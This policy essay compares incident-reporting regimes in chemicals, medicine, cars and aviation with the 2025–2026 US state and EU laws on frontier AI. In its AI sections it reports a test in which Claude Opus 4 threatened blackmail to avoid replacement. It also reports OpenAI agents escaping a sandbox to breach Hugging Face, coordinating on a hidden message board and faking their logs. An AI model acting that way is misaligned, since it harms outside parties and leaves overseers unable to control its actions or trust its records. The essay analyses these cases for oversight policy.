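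Crowell & Moring's *CSB's New Accidental Release Reporting Requirement* (2020) explains that accident reports are meant to help the US Chemical Safety Board decide which accidents to investigate, and a high reporting threshold suits that purpose. But the rule leaves out near misses, such as a toxic cloud that drifts across an empty car park, so the reports cannot show how often plants come close to disaster. California's AI law uses a similar threshold for most kinds of incident.

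Congress set a firmer timetable for a rule on reporting cyberattacks. A law signed in March 2022 gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

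CISA proposed its cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. It first postponed the rule until May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, 2025). After a lapse in government funding delayed meetings with industry, it expected to finalize the rule by September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, it was still under review on 10 November, and until it took effect only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

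Some of this delay had a reasonable cause. CISA's proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations, and many commenters wanted it to fit better with other federal reporting rules. But neither the 1990 law nor the 2022 law set any consequence if the agency failed to act. Congress has sometimes included one. In 1984 it told EPA to decide which hazardous wastes companies could safely bury, and made burial automatically illegal if EPA missed its deadlines. EPA largely kept to the timetable, and companies that wanted to keep burying waste had a reason to want the rules finished.

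### Trial results that never appear

The regulation that settled the details of the 2007 law on drug trials took effect only in January 2017. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials whose results had come due by September 2019. Only 41% had posted results within the one-year limit, and 64% had posted them at all, which left about 1,500 trials with no posted results. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

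Drug companies' odds of posting results on time were about three times those of universities and hospitals, and organisations that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few. Much of the non-compliance therefore probably came from institutions with nobody assigned to fill in the forms, rather than from companies hiding bad results.

The penalties were also weaker than they looked. The daily fines of up to $10,000 begin only if the violator fails to correct the problem within 30 days of a formal notice from the FDA. Until then it can owe at most $10,000 in total, so an organisation can safely wait for a notice before posting its results.

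The FDA sent its first notice to Acceleron Pharma, over a kidney cancer trial, in April 2021, more than thirteen years after the law passed. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful of notices and had fined nobody. It had also sent dozens of preliminary letters, and most recipients then posted their results, so modest enforcement might have achieved a lot.

NIH could have withheld grants from researchers who did not report trial results. In 2022 the health department's inspector general examined 72 trials that NIH had funded or run and found that results were missing for 25 and had been posted late for another 12. NIH had kept funding researchers who had not complied.

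The car safety regulator, NHTSA, eventually punished violations of its early-warning rules more severely, but in Honda's case only after eleven years of omissions. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims and notices of deaths and injuries between 2003 and 2014, which it blamed partly on data entry errors. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million, half for those omissions and half for failing to report some warranty claims.

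### Side effects that doctors do not report

Drug companies generally have to tell regulators about serious side effects they learn of. They usually learn of them from doctors, who in many countries don't have to report them.

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had tried to measure how many reactions go unreported. Researchers typically searched a group of patients intensively for reactions, for example by going through hospital records, and compared their count with the number in the official reporting system. If they found 100 reactions and doctors had reported six of them, the under-reporting rate was 94%.

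That was the median across the studies. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In general practice the median was lower for serious reactions, at 80%, but in hospitals it remained about 95%.

These figures understate how useful reporting is. Researchers who search every record will find many mild, familiar reactions, such as dry mouth, that regulators have little need to hear about again. The studies also used different methods to decide whether a drug had caused a symptom. Even a few reports of a rare and distinctive illness can alert a regulator to a new problem.

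The variation in reporting rates is a bigger problem than the low average. If doctors always reported 6% of reactions, a regulator could estimate the total by multiplying the number of reports by about 17. But doctors reported 18% of reactions at one end of that middle range and 2% at the other, so 100 reports could mean about 560 reactions or 5,000. A drug may have more reports than its competitor because it is more dangerous or because its users' doctors are more alert.

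### Car data that few people analysed

After the General Motors ignition switch recall, the Transportation Department's inspector general examined how NHTSA used the early-warning data that carmakers had been sending it since 2003. The report, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), found problems at almost every stage.

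Carmakers chose which of about two dozen broad categories to file each claim under, and NHTSA did little to check their choices. Stalls caused by the same faulty ignition switch could be filed under the engine, the electrical system or something else, which would hide the pattern.

NHTSA then ran statistical tests on the data, but it did not consistently work out what results to expect from cars without a defect. Its staff therefore could not reliably tell a real trend from chance. Some of the staff who interpreted the tests told the auditors that they had no training in statistics.

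Consumer complaints received little more attention. One employee did the first review of all of them, about 330 a day in 2014, and passed on roughly a tenth. NHTSA staff also read a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal 2006 crash, but missed the connection the trooper had made between a Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch and the failure of its airbags to inflate.

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations. It had a fair excuse for missing the ignition switch defect, because its defects office had only about 50 employees to monitor more than 250 million vehicles. But Congress had created the early-warning system because NHTSA lacked data, and this case shows that the agency could miss a deadly defect even when it had the data.

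### Repeal and narrowing

Since 2010, large American sources of greenhouse gases have had to report their emissions each year. On 16 September 2025, EPA proposed permanently ending this requirement for 46 source categories, making 2024 emissions the last they would have to report (EPA, 2026). EPA said the change would save companies up to $2.4 billion and would not materially affect its core mission.

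EPA had still not completed the repeal by October 2026, but it had twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions. *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (EPA, 2026) moved the deadline from 31 March to 30 October 2026, which affected about 8,200 emitters, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). NRDC complained in *EPA Further Moves to Bury Climate Pollution Data* that EPA had not even opened its online system to companies that were willing to report. On 8 October EPA (2026) moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, while it continued to consider the repeal. The law therefore still requires companies to report, but the public has no 2025 figures from the rule.

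Many of the companies that must report did not want the programme to end. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* explains that businesses use the figures to comply with foreign laws and to show that their products have relatively low emissions. Repeal would also leave them with a growing number of state programmes that use different methods. New York, for instance, compares the warming effects of gases over 20 years, while California and EPA use 100 years.

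*Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) used public records to show that the oil and gas industry asked EPA to keep the programme while lobbying to weaken its revised rule on methane. In 2023 an analyst told a private trade meeting that the revision would be a "major PR headache" because companies would have to report emissions they had previously left out. One consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise by four to ten times, while another expected an increase of about 16%. A company can support a duty to report and still oppose the measurement method that would make its reports accurate.

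EPA's reporting rule on PFAS, the chemical family that includes PFOA, has also been delayed repeatedly. In October 2023 EPA required anyone who had made or imported PFAS, or products containing them, since 2011 to report the chemicals' uses, quantities, disposal and hazards. EPA postponed the start of reporting in September 2024 and May 2025 (Faegre Drinker). In April 2026 it postponed the start again, until 60 days after a revised rule takes effect or 31 January 2027 (EPA 2026).

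The revision EPA proposed in November 2025 would exempt imported products, PFAS at concentrations of 0.1% or less, and several other groups. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Scale Back TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule* says the exemption for imported products alone would excuse the large majority of the companies covered. There is a case for that exemption, since a shop that imported raincoats in 2012 may not know what was in the coating, but the rule already dealt with much of this problem by requiring only information that companies had or could reasonably obtain. The 0.1% limit is also generous, given that EPA limits PFOA in drinking water to four parts per trillion.

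On 21 November 2026, *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (Bergeson, 2026) still discussed potential next steps, which suggests that the rule remained unsettled.

### NASA's reporting system for aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they thought this meant they could descend at once to 1,800 feet. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly missed the ground. United had an internal reporting scheme and warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

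The FAA set up a national scheme the following spring and soon handed the reports over to NASA, whose Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA still pays for most of it.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form describing what happened. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it within a few working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as an error on a chart, they alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it, without identifying the reporter. They study some reports more closely and may phone the reporter with questions, which they could not do if the reports were anonymous.

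NASA then sends back the part of the form with the reporter's name and a date stamp. The reporter can use this to prove they filed within ten days, which is the condition for avoiding a fine or suspension. NASA removes other identifying details before adding the account to a public database.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year and has received more than two million since 1976. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

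Even so, nobody can use these numbers to calculate how often things go wrong. People choose whether to report, and are more likely to if they think the FAA may have noticed their mistake. If the FAA installed software to detect every plane flying at the wrong altitude, reports of altitude errors would probably rise even if pilots made fewer errors. Two pilots and a controller may also report the same event, and the reports do not include the number of flights that went normally. After duplicates are removed, the number of reports of one kind of mistake is at best the minimum number of times it happened.

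### What makes a reporting system work

NASA gets candid reports partly because it cannot punish anyone. It also cannot ground an aircraft or order a repair, so its reporting system works only alongside a regulator that can. Such a system may suit individuals better than companies, because a pilot who admits to misreading an instrument loses little, while a carmaker that admits to a defect may have to pay for a recall. Companies do respond to reduced penalties, though, as the chemical amnesty of 1991 showed.

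Aviation also shows that good reporting does not guarantee that anyone will act. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators searched existing FAA data and found 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. Pilots had also reported close calls there to NASA. The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport only after the collision. A reporting system needs staff whose job is to look for patterns and who can get a decision from someone with the power to make changes.

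Whether a late report has automatic consequences matters as much as the maximum fine. A pilot who misses the ten-day deadline for reporting an incident automatically loses the protection from penalties that a timely report provides. A European manufacturer that fails to register a chemical cannot legally sell it. But a university that misses the deadline for reporting clinical trial results faces no penalty unless the FDA pursues it, and the FDA seldom has. Automatic consequences are particularly useful when the agency is short of staff or has lost interest.

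Outsiders can make up for some of an agency's neglect if they can see which reports are missing. DeVito and colleagues were able to build a website that automatically lists every overdue clinical trial and the organisation responsible for it, because trials have to appear in a public register. NHTSA publishes carmakers' reports of deaths and injuries, but it keeps their counts of warranty claims, consumer complaints and field reports confidential to protect commercial information. Insurers and universities therefore cannot search those counts for patterns that the agency's staff have overlooked.

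## What AI developers test, publish and must report

The leading AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release and publish many of the results. Most of them started before any law required it. They have been more open than drug companies, which for years published mainly the trials that made their products look good, or Firestone, which kept its claims data to itself.

Some of the results are embarrassing. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an experiment in which researchers let Claude Opus 4 learn that a new model would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer to avoid being replaced, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The scenario was artificial, and outsiders would probably never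 have heard of it if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

Developers have several reasons to publish. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish plans for managing severe risks. Publishing may also help developers recruit, because many AI researchers worry about those risks and can choose where to work. It is less damaging to an AI developer than it would be to a carmaker, because most of the results concern what a model might do rather than people it has already hurt. Some results, such as a model's skill at breaking into computers, may even impress customers.

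### Inside a safety report

Developers usually call these reports system cards or model cards. The longest run to more than a hundred pages.

Much of a typical report covers dangerous abilities. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer might ask it to solve laboratory problems that normally need an expert, or compare how well people do with the model against how well others do with only the internet. Developers also test the model's hacking skills and check whether it lies to users or tries to avoid monitoring. The report also describes safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons, and how well they worked when testers tried to get around them.

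The developer then compares the results with thresholds it has set in its safety framework, a separate document. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its version the Preparedness Framework. The company has promised to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that reaches a threshold.

The developer still chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model and writes the summary. AI has no equivalent of the drug trial register, so a reader cannot tell whether a developer ran ten tests and reported only seven.

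### Missing and disputed information

Developers have also published some model cards only after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's company, released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how their models affected people after release. Part of the fall came from new questions and newly added companies, so it does not show that every developer became more secretive.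 The index covers much more than safety, but the lack of information about effects after release is a serious gap in the monitoring of models already in use.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI had released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its hacking ability as "high". The Midas Project alleged that the framework required extra safeguards against such a model itself acting harmfully, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI denied breaking its framework or the law. It said the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not do.

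OpenAI may have intended this reading from the start, but it had written the rule itself and clarified the meaning when a model seemed to fall under it. A year earlier the dispute would have been about a broken promise, but by 2026 California law required OpenAI to comply with its framework.

### California: a duty to publish and a narrow duty to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers all frontier developers, including those that have only started training a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. Most of its requirements apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

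A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, either in a transparency report or in a system card.

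Smaller frontier developers have to publish much less. Their transparency reports cover matters such as a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but do not have to cover safety tests.

A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

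All frontier developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
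- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last kind includes near misses. A developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody gets hurt, although the thieves could use the model for years. Nor would it normally have to report a model that escaped control and did $200 million in damage without injuring anyone, unless the model had deceived the developer in the process. The reporting threshold became controversial after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

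SB 53's whistleblower protections contain a second, slightly broader definition of "critical safety incident", which also includes the theft of weights if it leads to property damage. An employee responsible for managing such risks could therefore be dealing with an incident that meets this definition but that the company does not have to report.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the emergency office is only required to review developers' reports.

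Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it.

The incident reports and internal summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature a yearly report that combines information about the incidents and leaves out names. If few incidents occur, the public may learn very little from it.

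The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in less than a day. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but do not face this fine if they fail to.

SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish, and also to report. It requires testing only indirectly, because a large developer must do whatever testing its own framework promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks, and could drop an inconvenient promise by publishing an update. This is a fair description of the text. In practice, customers, journalists and staff would criticize a developer that admitted to doing nothing,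 but they might not criticize one that gradually weakened its tests.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and signed them in March 2026.

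*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers in New York must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement with the state every two years and help pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the department may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. New York's regulator therefore has a source of money for staff and can respond to gaps in the law without waiting for the legislature. But the final Act has no whistleblower protections, and legislators dropped an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits.

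Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 after the state senate passed it 52 to 5. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the Act. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* gives the deadline for incident reports as 72 hours. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

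A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, which is different from testing the model. Suppose the framework promises one short hacking test before each release. An auditor can check that the developer ran the test and described the result honestly. But the developer could still pass the audit if the test was too weak to reveal a dangerous ability. The audit requirement therefore addresses false or selective claims better than it addresses weak tests.

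LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. None of the three states has filled this gap, which is serious for software because a developer may routinely delete the logs needed to find out what a model did.

### The European Union: a duty to test

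The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has covered general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Companies that supply these models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

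Suppliers of those models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death can qualify, as can serious property damage far below California's $1 billion threshold.

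Under a voluntary code of practice, companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

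The EU requires companies to publish much less of their safety results than California does. Under the code, a company must send its full framework and model report to the AI Office, but must publish summaries only when necessary to address systemic risk. The EU also does not require an independent investigation of incidents, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes.

In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August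 2027 to comply.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Much the same | Much the same, with the framework from 2028 | Summary of training data; safety summaries only where necessary, under the code |
| Duty to report | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
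| Duty to test | Only what the developer's framework promises | Same | Same | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Not in the Act; the code often expects outside evaluators |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### SB 1047 and the veto

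California's first attempt was much stricter. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, proposed SB 1047, which covered models that exceeded the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training, including a way to shut the model down completely. They would have had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, keep the results and hire outside auditors. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

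SB 1047 therefore required developers to test. It also restricted what they could do after a bad result, and this restriction probably worried them most.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and many technology investors opposed California's AI regulation bill. Elon Musk supported it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field. Anthropic criticised an early version, but after amendments told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that the Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, despite criticism from Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House.

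The opponents' best argument was that the bill could discourage developers from releasing model weights for anyone to download. Thousands of small companies that can't afford to train their own models build products on these. Once a developer releases the weights, it can't control how other people modify them, and it can't shut down every copy. If it might have to pay for harm done by somebody else's modified version, the safest choice is to stop releasing weights. A startup that never came near the $100 million threshold could then lose the free model its business depends on. Late amendments limited the developer's responsibility for modified models and narrowed the shutdown requirement, which reduced the problem but did not remove the developer's incentive to be cautious.

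Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but largely for a different reason. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He argued that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

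### What SB 53 gave up

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The request was reasonable in principle, because duplicate paperwork does little for safety. But the EU's code sends most safety documents to officials rather than the public, so the change could have left Californians without the published reports that were the bill's main purpose. The final law lets developers comply through federal rules only for incident reporting, and only if those rules are at least as strict as California's.

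Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They argued that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million penalty was too high for a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. They also feared that hackers or foreign governments would steal the risk summaries sent to the emergency office. That concern is serious because a description of how a model gets around its controls could help an attacker. The 15-day objection is weaker because a developer can file a short report and amend it later.

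The same groups complained that the bill exempted small companies from most of its requirements, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small developer could build a powerful model. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that regulation burdens startups, since a law that covered every dangerous model would have to cover some small firms. But deciding which models to cover is a real problem. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of the frontier catches relatively harmless models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass a fixed threshold even if their models are years behind the best.

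Legislators made many concessions in the bill's last weeks. They dropped the yearly outside audits, which would have started in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They limited several kinds of reportable incidents to cases of actual harm. They also made risk assessments of models in internal use confidential and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including the outside experts whom developers hire to attack their models. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

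Anthropic supported SB 53. It told legislators that the requirements would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure. A chemical company that tests alone faces the same problem. Supporting the bill was easy for Anthropic because it had little to change. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

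Some opponents had meanwhile turned to elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

### The case for a single national rule

Opponents of state AI laws argue that one state should not set policy for the whole country. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, argues that bills like those in California and New York may be unconstitutional because they impose costs on other states that outweigh the local benefits. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states.

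Adam Thierer told Congress at the hearing "AI at a Crossroads" that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending nationwide and that a patchwork of rules would hold the United States back in its competition with China. The cost of following many different laws falls hardest on small firms. Google can assign a team of lawyers to each state's laws, while a company with twelve employees might have to stop selling in some states.

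This argument is strong against AI laws in general, which cover everything from hiring to chatbots for children. It is much weaker against the three frontier laws, which closely resemble each other and place most of their duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. A developer can deal with the different deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

The audits in Illinois are harder to defend. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* argues that without a trusted framework for evaluation, auditors will produce inconsistent or even meaningless results. AI has no equivalent of the accounting standards that financial auditors use. Illinois has left time for standards to develop before 2028, but they may not. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, Daniel Didech, said a federal approach would be better.

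Another objection is that these laws regulate the wrong companies. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. A hospital knows more than OpenAI about how its doctors use a chatbot, but it can't test whether the underlying model deceives its developer. The objection is therefore a better argument for adding rules for organizations that use AI than for dropping the rules for developers.

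Some commentators who are usually wary of regulation accept mandatory transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls it the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. OpenAI has also changed its position. According to MultiState, it endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard, calling this "reverse federalism".

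### Federal bills

Congress has considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from states whose laws conflicted with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow legislation, but the order did not stop the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

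More recent federal proposals would require reporting in exchange for preempting state laws. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would turn the three states' approach into federal law. The FRONTIER Act also pairs reporting with preemption.

A discussion draft has not yet been formally introduced as a bill. Ten days after the draft appeared, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Congress had stalled on AI regulation while the states pressed ahead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

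A federal law would give developers one set of deadlines and regulators instead of several. If Congress copied California's SB 53 and overrode other states' laws, Illinois would lose its audit requirement and New York would lose its power to add reporting requirements. If Congress copied Illinois's law, large developers would face outside audits wherever they were based. Neither version would by itself require a developer to run a test it had not promised in its own framework.

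## How AI reporting rules fared in the incidents of 2026

California's SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The break-in was the first prominent test of a law requiring AI developers to report incidents, and state officials concluded that SB 53 did not apply.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent working without human direction had broken into its systems. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own.

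Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, on computers that should have had no access to the open internet. The models got out anyway and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because it might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only inside the test.

OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the groups reported in late August that agents had left each other messages on a hidden message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

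The investigators learned this only because OpenAI gave them access, which came with limits. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or whether it had responded properly to what it knew. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought they had done a good job but said the report hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains little about how the company behaved. General Motors, by contrast, had asked its investigator to find out why it took so long to recall its faulty ignition switches.

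### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a more tentative conclusion in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, which compares the breach with each of the four kinds of critical safety incident that SB 53 makes reportable.

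Three of the four kinds of reportable incident (unauthorised access to a model's weights, a catastrophe and loss of control) require actual harm. The breach seems to fit loss of control well, but nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so none of the three applies.

That leaves deception, which does not require any harm. But the model must have deceived its developer outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

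When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to finish the task. The faked logs make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but the logs became public only after Snow testified.

The law's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as Arnold and Llerena note, doesn't seem to have planned for an attack on a real company. KQED made the exception sound wider than it is when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

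Arnold and Llerena thought the risk condition would be the hardest to satisfy, because the breach did limited damage and came nowhere near killing dozens of people. But it is reasonable to argue that the breach met the condition, because SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the ways a model can contribute to a catastrophe, and these agents had carried out such an attack. Snow's reading is defensible, but no court has tested it.

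This uncertainty is a serious flaw in a reporting rule. To know whether it must report an incident, a developer first has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether the incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to supply that kind of information.

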